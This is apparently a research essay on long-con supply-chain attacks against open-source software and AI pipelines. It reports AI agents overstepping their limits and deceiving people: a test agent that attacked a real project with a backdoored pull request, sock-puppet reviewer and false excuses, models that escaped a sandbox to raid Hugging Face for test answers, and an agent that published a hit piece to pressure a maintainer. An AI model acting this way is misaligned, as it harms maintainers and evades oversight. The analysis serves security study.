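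The Axios attack of March 2026 took more preparation. Axios is a popular JavaScript library for fetching data over the web. *Re* (Solar Designer, 2026), a reply on an open-source security mailing list, reproduces much of the public post-mortem by its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited Saayman to a chat workspace with the company's branding. The workspace had plausible conversations and what he later presumed were fake profiles of the staff and of other open-source maintainers. He then joined a video meeting in which several people were apparently taking part. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, which gave the attackers control of his machine and, through it, his npm account.

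The attackers published the first malicious version of Axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. Users began reporting it about 40 minutes later, and the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another member of the project noticed the deletions, warned the community and contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15. In *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*, Willison (2026) finds Saayman's mistake easy to understand because he often has to install meeting software at the last moment and clicks "yes" to everything to avoid being late.

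The attackers spent two weeks in friendly contact with Saayman under a false name. Unlike the xz attacker, they did no work on Axios, and nobody on the project considered giving them a role. They used Saayman's trust to get a program onto his computer, and from then on the attack was an ordinary account takeover.

The malicious version was available for just under three hours. In that time, SecurityWeek reports, an automated process that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran it. That process had access to the certificate that assures customers that ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and other programs come from OpenAI. Partly because of the timing, OpenAI believes the attackers did not take the certificate. With it, they might have been able to pass off malware as OpenAI's software. The attack exposed an AI company through a general-purpose library, although nothing suggests that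 the attackers had chosen OpenAI in advance.

Voss, in *Eighty-Eight Minutes*, describes how one account republished 144 packages of Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, in the early hours of 17 June 2026. Each had a single new line, which added a malicious dependency with a name much like that of a popular date library. One publishing account can therefore do a lot of damage, but the republished packages don't show how the attacker got the account. On 20 August attackers published malicious versions of three packages for the programming language Rust, including the widely used arrayref. McCarthy and Read, of the security company Wiz, found in *Rust Supply Chain Attack on arrayref* (2026) that the infrastructure behind this attack overlapped with that of the Axios and Mastra attacks, which they attribute to North Korea. If the same people were behind all of these, theft is the likelier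 explanation for Mastra as well.

The Rust project's security team thinks someone compromised the arrayref author's computer or credentials, and does not suspect the author of malice. According to *Supply chain attack on arrayref* (Goregaokar, 2026), the team received a first report at 07:15 UTC, and the attackers published two of their three malicious versions about 20 minutes later. The team deleted each version 86 to 107 minutes after its release. The added dependency was the first in arrayref's ten-year history, so anyone who looked at the change would have had reason to ask about it.

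Four weeks later the Rust project warned its members about approaches very like the one that caught Saayman. *Be alert* (Harvey, 2026) describes invitations to video calls about a job, a project or a contract, from companies with new but plausible profiles. During the call the attackers try to get the target to install supposedly missing audio software or to run a command. The warning covers members of the Rust project and owners of popular packages. It mentions no victim and does not connect the calls with arrayref. The attackers evidently wanted the accounts of people who were already trusted, so that they didn't have to earn trust themselves.

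### Waiting, buying and changing sides

OVHcloud, a French cloud company, publishes a tool that lets customers manage its services by typing commands. On 19 October 2026, someone used a contributor's GitHub account to replace the files in five existing releases with malware that searched for passwords and other secrets. The files were up for 94 minutes, and a customer noticed them before the company did. *OVHcloud CLI Supply Chain Compromise* (Bisi, 2026) reports that this customer had recorded the genuine file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, and checked it automatically. The customer's report, quoted in *OVHCloud repository hacked* (Targett, 2026), said the change might be a legitimate rebuild.

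The attack was fast, but the break-in behind it may have happened seven months earlier. Markovic (2026), in *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub*, reports that analysts at OpenSourceMalware found that someone had altered several of the contributor's personal projects in March and hidden a malicious program in them. The analysts connect this with GlassWorm, a group that has targeted software developers since at least early 2025. They say the link between the March break-in and the October attack is an inference, so different people may have carried them out.

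If the inference is right, this attacker held the account for longer than the event-stream affair lasted. It was still an account takeover, because OVHcloud trusted the real contributor, and the attacker did nothing useful for the company during those months. A thief who waits also runs a growing risk that the owner will change a password or clean up an infected machine, whereas a con artist who keeps doing good work becomes harder to doubt.

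Buying a project is harder to classify. The service polyfill.io supplied websites with small pieces of code that helped older browsers display modern pages. According to OpenSourceMalware, its eventual attacker bought the domain name and the GitHub organization when they came up for sale. The case falls outside the definition because the sellers were entitled to sell, and the buyer acquired real authority with money instead of work. For the websites that used the service, the result was much the same as in a long con, because their pages kept loading code from an address they had good reason to trust. But a sale happens on a particular day, and users who hear of it can reconsider, whereas a volunteer's slow rise gives them no clear moment to do so.

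OpenSourceMalware discusses event-stream once as a case of long-term trust building and again as the takeover of an abandoned project, and both descriptions are fair. Tarr wrote afterwards that a popular package gives its maintainer "literally nothing" once the work stops being fun. A maintainer in that position may not ask much of someone who offers to take over.

A maintainer may also earn authority honestly and abuse it later, perhaps because of a grievance, a bribe or a threat. This is not a long con, because the maintainer had no hidden plan while earning trust. But the public record would look the same in both cases until the harmful release, and even afterward it might be impossible to tell which had happened, as the dispute over Jia Tan's motives shows.

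The distinction between a con artist and a sincere maintainer who later turns malicious still matters, because they call for partly different precautions. Checking a newcomer's identity could expose a con artist who invented one, but it wouldn't reveal that a sincere person will turn malicious three years later. A rule that no maintainer can publish a release alone would hinder both, as well as someone who had stolen a maintainer's account.

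### How common is it?

Xz is the only case here that clearly has all three features and also ended in a harmful release. Event-stream is a second if "earning" is defined loosely. Stolen accounts have repeatedly caused incidents. Bisi lists several more from 2026 and finds the same sequence in them: a trusted source of software, a short period of exposure, malware that reads whatever secrets it can find, and a rush to replace those secrets.

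One reading is that long cons really are rare, because they take too much effort and risk for most criminals. In September 2025 attackers took over the account behind the Chalk and Debug packages with a fake support email, sent from a domain they had registered three days earlier. OpenSourceMalware points out that an attacker can send the same email to dozens of maintainers and needs only one of them to fall for it. A long con occupies a capable programmer for months or years on a single project, and an unrelated technical decision can ruin it at the last moment, as nearly happened with xz. AI agents that can keep up a false persona may reduce this work. The aftermath of xz also gives some support to this reading. Maintainers had every reason to think back over suspicious approaches, but the reports made public that spring consisted of a set of clumsy emails and a four-year-old merge request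 that may have been innocent.

The other reading is that the public record is bound to miss long cons. Someone who publishes from a stolen account leaves obvious clues, such as a release the real owner did not make. Much of what is known about recent attacks comes from security companies that scan new packages for malicious code, but a long con in its early stages contains none. If the attacker gives up, or is still waiting, the project's history shows only a helpful volunteer. If the attacker finishes by planting a subtle flaw, people may take it for a bug, and the F-Droid case shows that even the developer who finds such a flaw may be unable to tell whether it was deliberate.

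The way the known cases came to light supports this second reading. Nobody suspected right9ctrl or Jia Tan until their malicious code caused visible symptoms, a warning about an outdated function in one case and slow logins in the other. Snyk thinks the event-stream attack would probably have stayed hidden for a long time without the warning. More careful programming might have prevented both symptoms. It would be odd if everyone who attempted a long con had made such mistakes, though two cases are too few to estimate how many others avoided them.

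Fast attacks and long cons also suit different aims, so the number of one is weak evidence of the number of the other. Malware that steals passwords finishes its work soon after someone installs it, so an hour and a half on a download page may be enough. The event-stream attacker had to wait for a particular company to build and ship a particular app. The xz backdoor had to pass through the test versions of Linux distributions before it could reach most servers. Attackers seldom keep a stolen account long enough for that. People noticed the malware in "is", Axios, arrayref and the OVHcloud tool within about six hours, while the malicious code in event-stream and xz survived for weeks under the names of legitimate maintainers. Scanning has improved since 2018, which accounts for some of the gap. But an attacker who needs to go unnoticed for weeks still has a reason to seek legitimate maintainer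 access, however easy phishing becomes.

Long cons are therefore a small share of discovered attacks, and there is no good basis for estimating how many are under way. The last two years of records are especially weak evidence about imitators. An imitator who read about xz in March 2024, sent a first patch to another project the next day and then took as long as Jia Tan did would not have been ready until the end of August 2026.

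## AI agents as contributors and as social engineers

If long cons are rare, one likely reason is that few attackers can spare a capable programmer for as long as the xz attack took. AI agents can now write patches, tests and translations, and answer email in a consistent voice, for far less than a programmer's salary. They may be able to do most of the work of a long con. But the attacker also has to get a maintainer to trust the contributor, and cheap labor may not help much with that.

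Nobody has published a case of an AI agent carrying out a long con. The best-documented attempt by an agent to deceive a real maintainer happened by accident during a government test.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can break into computer networks by asking an agent to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, called a cyber range. In July 2026 it ran a challenge of this kind 122 times, using seven models and two ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs agents went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

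Most of the 19 belong to one line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. It searched the internet for anything connected with its task and found a public GitHub project that was unrelated to AISI but whose name happened to match the theme of the exercise. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent planned to get malicious code into the project, wait for an automatic update to carry it onto a machine inside the simulated network, and take over that machine. The attack on the project was real, although no such update was ever going to happen.

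The agent opened a pull request that combined a working bug fix with malicious code. If the maintainer had merged it, the code would have compromised anyone developing the project and anyone who later downloaded its installers. The agent also emailed two developers under false names, sometimes with malicious files, and planted instructions for any AI coding tools that might read the project's pages.

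Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the proposed change and warned the maintainer publicly that it contained malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on his interview with Reuters, recounts the argument that followed. The agent altered the code, kept urging the maintainer to merge it, and at one point claimed that the malicious part was left over by accident from private testing. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report with a summary of the agent's reasoning, which says the comment should read as independent feedback.

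Demir did not realize that he was arguing with an AI agent. When two people seemed to disagree with him, he began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and found that he had been right. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons. Even the testing carried some risk, because according to the diagram, the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment of an outsider, apparently Demir, who was suspicious of its code and was testing it.

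The attempt lasted about 34 hours and was not a long con, because the agent held no authority over the project and had done no earlier work to earn any. Like the F-Droid contributor of 2020, it was trying to get the maintainer to accept one change. But the attempt reproduced the social pressure of the xz case, with a single agent writing the code, defending it and supplying its own supporter. The supporter had some effect, since Demir wavered even though he had already read and correctly understood the code.

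AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Agents had been acting outside the exercise since 25 July, and AISI had nothing in place to watch them as they worked. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, found the pull request, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI then began searching its older tests for similar behavior and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time of the article.

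### How far the incident generalizes

Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but The Hacker News points out that these are counts, not rates, and that the two models may not have faced matching conditions. Comparing the share of runs with unsanctioned actions is a little fairer. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. These figures are also unreliable because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI says that Sol, in one of its two actions, reused a GitHub credential that another lab's agent had left in public.

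AISI's own choices also made the behavior more likely. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access and did not tell them what they must not do online. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. In some runs it gave the agents the wrong prompt, written for the easier of the two ranges, which led them to conclude that they could not solve the task within its intended limits. AISI does not think the faulty prompt fully explains the behavior, since agents in some other runs overstepped with correct instructions. Willison was surprised by the open internet access, and given that and the missing filters, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

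AISI stresses that the public does not get these models in this form, which is a good reason not to expect an ordinary coding assistant to invent reviewers. It is less reassuring about a deliberate attacker, who would look for a model without filters. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, for defensive security work, and iTnews reports that those customers get it without the classifiers that Anthropic builds into its general-release model. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the maker's filters. In a separate comparison, AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

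AISI was also unsure at first whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the point just before the agent submitted the malicious change. A long-running agent can work from a written summary of its progress, and the researchers added statements to this summary saying or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it about the maintainer directly.

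With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for its behavior in these reruns. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect something like motivated reasoning, in which the model settles on a plan and then finds reasons to think it harmless. For example, Mythos 5 often took an instruction file for a coding agent as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses coding tools would have the same file.

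Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked after answering that doing so would hurt real people, though for some of them the result depended on how the question was worded. The sixth, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it was also more likely to suspect that it was being tested, so its result is hard to interpret. METR, an independent evaluation group, is due to review the incident separately. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own assessment called the behavior severe.

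These results matter for the cost of a long con because an operator who delegated one to an AI agent would need the agent to keep lying to a maintainer for months. A model that stopped halfway would be of little use. With their filters off, most of these models continued even when they could state what was wrong with the plan. But the experiment gave them at most 50 further steps, so it is weak evidence about how they would behave over months.

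### Helping first, attacking later

The Mythos 5 agent did not try to win the maintainer's trust with honest work first, but GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, sometimes did in simulation. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an AISI evaluation published in September 2026. The researchers gave Astra hard security challenges on which earlier attempts had failed, in settings where internet access seemed to be available by chance. Other models simulated everything Astra encountered online, so no real project was at risk.

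Astra went outside its assignment and attacked simulated open-source projects in 60 of 499 samples, or about 12%. It wrote malicious changes and invented identities to deceive developers, and in some cases submitted legitimate contributions to build trust before trying to get malicious code accepted. When the researchers explicitly prohibited internet access, the rate fell to 2 in 500.

This is the closest published parallel between an AI agent's behavior and a long con. It combines useful work with hidden intent. The test record shows that intent, whereas investigators could never establish Jia Tan's with certainty. Nobody told the model to use this approach. However, all of this took place within single simulated exercises, and Astra often recognized that its surroundings might not be real. If it attacked because it thought nothing was at stake, the 12% figure is weaker evidence of how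 it would treat real maintainers. AISI has been running further experiments on this, and it warns that other models have wrongly declared that real surroundings were simulated before taking unauthorized actions.

A clear instruction prevented most of the attacks, as the drop to 0.4% shows. This helps people who use such models honestly, but it does not protect against an operator who wants the attack to happen.

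### Ambiguous agents on public projects

Three episodes in 2026 raised similar worries outside the laboratory, though nobody has shown that any of them was a long con.

An agent using the name "Kai Gritun" opened 103 pull requests to 95 repositories in two weeks. Jia Tan averaged about 24 commits a month and would have needed more than four months to make as many changes. The comparison is rough, because a pull request is only a proposal and Tan's commits were accepted work. A long con also seems less likely because at least 87 of the repositories received only one pull request, and a single patch is seldom enough to earn authority over a project. But each pull request adds to a public record of activity, which may impress a maintainer elsewhere who looks up the name without checking the contributions.

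In the second episode, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a performance improvement from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself. The agent then published an article attacking him by name. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

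Shambaugh thought a person might have told the agent to retaliate, either directly or in its "soul" document, the file of instructions that sets its personality. Or the agent might have come up with the idea itself, since its software let it edit that file. Someone has since come forward as its operator. Shambaugh thought the danger was much the same in either case, because one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article that attributed to him quotations an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew it.

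The third agent was active in the project that develops the installer for Fedora, a Linux distribution. An installer has full control of the machine while it runs, so a hidden flaw could do great damage. Two years earlier, Fedora was also among the distributions that included the backdoored xz in their development versions.

Maintainers compared some of these agents to xz even though nobody had found a backdoor. The comparison is understandable because, when a maintainer has to decide, a long con also looks like an unfamiliar account offering useful work. After a volunteer rejected its code, the matplotlib agent, MJ Rathbun, applied public pressure, as the accounts around Jia Tan had done to xz's maintainer, Lasse Collin. But the agent's motive was apparently to get its code accepted, and an openly hostile article is unlikely to earn a maintainer's trust. Collin gave way to complaints while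 someone friendly was offering to help, whereas MJ Rathbun both offered the help and applied the pressure.

A maintainer can ask a human newcomer what brought them to the project and judge whether the answer makes sense. Gooding points out that a maintainer who reviews an agent's contribution will probably see neither the task the agent was given nor the reasoning behind the contribution. The agent's operator may not know either. In July 2026, AISI's agents tried to attack software without AISI intending it, and AISI did not know for up to three days. If a harmful change gets through, it may therefore be impossible to say who intended the harm, or whether any person did.

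### Cheap work and the value of a track record

Shambaugh observes that many institutions assume "reputation is hard to build and hard to destroy". Open-source projects make the same assumption when they grant authority to people who have done good work. If an agent can do a year's worth of useful work in a few weeks, an attacker can apparently build a reputation for the cost of running the agent.

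Cheap labor from AI agents would also change an attacker's odds. The xz operation depended on a single project, whereas someone with a hundred agents could pursue a hundred projects at once and tolerate failing at most of them. Each project could have its own group of supporters, since one agent can evidently run more than one identity. Identities can also pass between agents, as when AISI's later agents picked up accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

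A track record is evidence of trustworthiness only while it is hard to fake. Once anyone can produce a hundred decent patches in two weeks, those patches are weak evidence about the person who submitted them, and a sensible maintainer will stop treating them as a reason for trust. Ghostty and Ladybird have limited outside code, mainly to reduce their workload, but the limits also mean that a stranger can no longer gain much trust there by contributing a lot.

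This reply is sound for projects with the resources to vet contributors in other ways. Debian, for example, can insist on meeting a candidate in person, which an AI agent cannot do. But much of what Jia Tan offered Collin was relief from work. A maintainer as overstretched as Collin might hand over routine tasks without judging the helper's character at all, because otherwise nobody would do them. Dominic Tarr gave away event-stream for little more than an offer of help, years before coding agents existed. Taking over a project like his never required much of the labor that AI saves.

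An AI agent can write patches quickly, but it cannot make a maintainer grant commit access any sooner, and xz's maintainer took more than a year to do so. Agents do make the wait easier for an attacker, who can use them to age a hundred accounts at once. If maintainers responded by trusting only long-established accounts, those accounts would become more attractive to thieves. In the attack on the "is" package, the attackers relied on a former owner's reputation.

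AI may also make maintainers less reliant on help from strangers. A volunteer whose own coding agent can write tests and sort bug reports has less reason to accept an unknown co-maintainer. Gooding reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidize defenders' access to its security tools, and that open-source maintainers with few security resources are among the first groups due to receive it. For now, though, the large number of AI-written bug reports probably leaves many maintainers needing more help.

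AI has probably made long cons much less work to attempt, but may also have made each attempt less likely to succeed. Nobody has measured either effect, so we can only guess whether successful long cons will become more common. The risk seems greatest in small projects with one overworked maintainer, where an attacker gains most by offering free labor and the maintainer is least able to turn it down.

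## The argument from xz to AI pipelines

An AI pipeline is the chain of data, software and tests that a developer uses to build a model, measure it and put it to work. The argument that someone might attack one by a long con has five steps:

1. AI developers depend on shared artifacts that a few people maintain.
2. An attacker can win those people over, as Jia Tan won over Lasse Collin.
3. A small change to such an artifact can alter a model's behavior or the measurement of it.
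4. Such a change is harder to recognize than malicious code.
5. A patient attacker therefore has reason to try.

Recent attacks show that AI pipelines depend on shared artifacts, and experiments show the effect of small changes. Attackers have won over maintainers of ordinary software, but it is an inference that they could do the same with maintainers of AI artifacts. There is partial evidence that altered behavior is harder to recognize than malicious code. The last step, about what an attacker would find worthwhile, is entirely an inference.

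### Dependence on shared tools

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets a program use AI models from many companies through one interface. People install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* on the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks (2026). On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions that searched for passwords and keys on any machine that installed them.

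The attackers reached LiteLLM through one of its build tools, without having to befriend anyone there. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, trace the theft to Trivy, a security scanner in its automated build process. LiteLLM had not fixed the version of Trivy, so the process ran a compromised one that could read the long-lived credentials LiteLLM used to publish releases. The attackers then uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, without touching the library's main source code.

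An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM in its product, noticed the attack because the malware had a bug. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the malware kept launching copies of itself until the machine crashed. The engineer's project used an older, safe version of LiteLLM, but an add-on in their code editor also depended on the library, and the editor had fetched the newest version six minutes after its upload.

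FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the investigation. The engineer, who had no training in security research, worked with the coding agent Claude Code. The agent first blamed its own runaway session and said the suspicious commands were not malware. It found the malicious file after about half an hour, and only because the engineer kept asking. The public repository had no release matching the version on PyPI, which pointed to stolen publishing credentials. After FutureSearch published its warning, hundreds of bots flooded the GitHub discussion of the attack.

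By its own count, PyPI blocked the malicious versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after the first upload, and people had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. Dholakia and Jaff give about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible, because the engineer downloaded a fresh malicious copy more than an hour after the upload to confirm the finding. PyPI also estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was latest.

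The attack reached Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion that recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, but it was unclear how the group obtained it. According to unconfirmed reports, the breach may have compromised customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. The reported harm was the copying of data, and Nolan mentions no sign that anyone altered it.

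Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to WIRED reporting cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that credentials from more than 2,500 organizations may have leaked.

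Attackers also compromised other AI tools that spring. In April they published a malicious version of element-data, a machine-learning monitoring tool downloaded more than a million times a month. Ars Technica's *Open source package with 1 million monthly downloads stole user credentials* (2026) reports that it stayed up for about 12 hours. In May a wider campaign included a malicious version of the French AI company Mistral's Python package, according to LiteLLM's incident reports (2026).

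These cases show that AI developers depend heavily on shared software. They are weaker evidence that only a few people maintain it, since LiteLLM has a company behind it with a chief executive and paid engineers. But one set of stolen credentials was enough to publish to all its users. LiteLLM is also ordinary software, not a dataset, an evaluation harness or a set of agent instructions, so the attack is weak evidence of how widely developers share those other resources.

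Leading laboratories also keep much of their data and testing private. Someone who took over a public dataset might find that the most capable models were never trained on it, or that their developers had filtered and rebuilt it first. Mercor's breach weakens this objection, because even private training data may come from a supplier that uses public tools. Private tests can also be connected to public platforms. When OpenAI ran an internal test of hacking ability in July 2026, some of the answers were on the sharing site Hugging Face.

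Neither example shows that an outsider could change a leading laboratory's data by taking over a public project, so the objection still largely applies to those laboratories. It applies less to universities, small companies and anyone else who builds directly on public data and models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program, says it is impractical for any single organization to vet such outside material fully.

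### Winning over the maintainers

Collin and event-stream's Dominic Tarr were volunteers with good reason to welcome help. AI developers also depend on software that volunteers maintain in their spare time, and some of those volunteers are probably in the same position.

Organizations, rather than lone maintainers, often run datasets and evaluation harnesses, including the MONET image dataset and the Inspect Evals tests. An organization with a payroll can hire help instead of accepting it from a stranger. After the March attack, for example, LiteLLM advertised for a security engineer and for someone to keep its build process secure. A paid team can also give a newcomer one narrow task, whereas Collin was effectively the only maintainer of xz and had little choice but to share the whole project.

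Paid maintainers may be vulnerable too, since some of them work alone. Organizations also hand projects over, as the groups that started Inspect Evals did. Nothing about that transfer is suspicious, but it shows that control of a collection of evaluations can move within a few years. Research teams may also have little time for a dataset after publishing the accompanying paper. An approach like Tan's therefore seems plausible against small or neglected AI projects and much less plausible against well-funded ones, though no published case tests either guess.

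This step is also in tension with the claim that harmful changes are hard to recognize. If reviewers cannot tell a harmful change to a dataset from a harmless one, a stranger could submit the harmful one as an ordinary contribution, without first spending years on useful work to gain authority.

A maintainer's authority would still help an attacker. When the xz backdoor caused errors, Tan could offer an explanation and publish a replacement, because by then Tan ran the releases. A one-time contributor whose change produced odd results would have no such control over the response. But the long con is only one of several ways a bad change might enter a shared dataset, and it may well not be the most common.

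### Small changes and their visibility

Fairly direct evidence supports the claim that small changes can matter. Experiments have shown that data poisoning, which means placing examples in training data to change how a model behaves, can give a model a hidden backdoor. Coding agents follow many of the instructions in a project's files, and ordinary bugs have caused evaluation harnesses to produce badly wrong scores.

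An experimenter, however, usually controls the whole training process, while an attacker who altered a public dataset would control only that dataset. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality text, mix in data from elsewhere and train the model further. The effect of the change might have disappeared by the time anyone used the model, and the attacker might never find out. This is a serious difficulty for attacks on data, but it matters much less for attacks on harnesses and agent instructions, because an altered scoring rule or instruction can take effect the next time someone runs the software.

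Reese and colleagues describe a program whose findings give some support to the claim that such changes are harder to recognize than malicious code. The program began work in 2020 on detecting deliberately hidden backdoors in AI models. It found that these backdoors stay dormant in normal testing, that existing detection methods do not scale to large language models, and that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be sure the model is clean. Models also pick up similar weaknesses by accident from ordinary training data, so a defender who finds one may be unable to tell whether anybody planted it. But the program examined finished models and did not cover the search for poisoned training data, so its results do not directly compare an altered dataset with malicious code.

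One could object that malicious code can also be hard to recognize, as the xz case showed. But a harmful line in an agent's instruction file might be a plain English sentence that any reviewer could read and question.

This objection is fair for instructions, but there is a good reply to it for data and scores. People discovered the malicious code in LiteLLM, event-stream and xz because it caused visible side effects. An altered dataset or scoring rule may cause none, so somebody would have to doubt the result itself to discover the change.

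### Theft or patience

None of the sources cited here reports a completed long con against an AI dataset, an evaluation harness or a set of agent instructions. The LiteLLM attackers used stolen credentials instead of earning authority over the project. Both facts are weak evidence against the idea that attackers find patience worthwhile, because a successful long con might be mistaken for an odd habit in a model or a mistake in a benchmark.

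A larger problem for the argument is that theft is much quicker than a long con. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face's internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in the company's data-processing software and ran code on one of its machines. The intruder then collected credentials, spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend, and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets.

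Five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which had carried out the attack during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work so that it could measure the most they could do. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied its packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and took them from its production database.

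Fortune (2026) reports that the models took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The failures hardly mattered because the models could immediately try something else. The intrusion lasted four days, whereas Jia Tan needed nearly two and a half years to get a backdoor into xz. It did not require gaining the trust of anyone at Hugging Face or getting a maintainer's approval.

OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on its own side. Hugging Face used language models to sort through its security alerts, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It ran an open-weight model on its own machines for this analysis because commercial models had blocked it, as their filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers.

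Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and it confirmed that its published software was clean. But as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an investigation can show that no unauthorized package was released without showing that the intruder couldn't have released one. The models were also looking for test answers and had no apparent reason to alter anybody's dataset. The case shows how fast an intruder can get close to shared AI data, but it is poor evidence about whether an intruder could change that data without being caught.

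Defenders of the argument can reply that speed is not all that matters to an attacker. Changing a model's behavior may take longer than stealing passwords, because an altered dataset has no effect until somebody trains on it. That could be months later, and if the owner notices the alteration first, they can replace the dataset with a clean version. An attacker who wants to change a model's behavior would therefore need changes that last, and a maintainer's accepted changes normally do.

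LiteLLM's second compromise complicates this reply. In May 2026 the company accidentally published the master key to an internal tool that runs its AI agents. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company removed the file containing it but never revoked the key, which still worked in October. An attacker used the key to take control of all the company's GitHub repositories. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, counts three stolen GitHub tokens. On 21 October, despite the precautions LiteLLM had added after March, its own release process "built, signed and published" a malicious version.

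So a thief can also keep access for months and produce a release that seems to come from the proper source. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach. People noticed both this attack and the one in March quickly, perhaps as much because the attackers were spreading malware to thousands of machines as because of how they got in. A thief who made one quiet change to a dataset might go unnoticed for much longer.

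A patient attacker has a firmer advantage over a thief after the attack is discovered. A theft gives the victim something definite to investigate, such as a stolen credential or a period of unauthorized access. After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its keys and checked its last 20 versions, which an outside firm also reviewed. Those checks might have caught an alteration that had gone unnoticed until then, but nobody audits a trusted maintainer's work this way until they suspect the maintainer.

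Someone who wants passwords, test answers or a copy of private data therefore has little reason to spend years helping a volunteer. A long con makes more sense for someone who wants to influence many versions of a shared artifact and can tolerate failure. Even that attacker would have to weigh it against quietly using a stolen key or submitting a single contribution that reviewers cannot properly judge.

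## Training datasets

To change what a model learns, an attacker has to get documents into its training data and keep them there until somebody trains on them. Language models learn in two main stages, and different people supply the data for each. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous amount of general text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers use far fewer examples to turn it into an assistant or an agent. They often begin with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. A long con against a dataset makes sense only if someone in a position of trust can alter one of these kinds of data much more easily than a stranger can.

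The malicious dataset in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 ran code on the computers that processed it. This attack differs from data poisoning, which works through what the model learns.

### From a web page to a model

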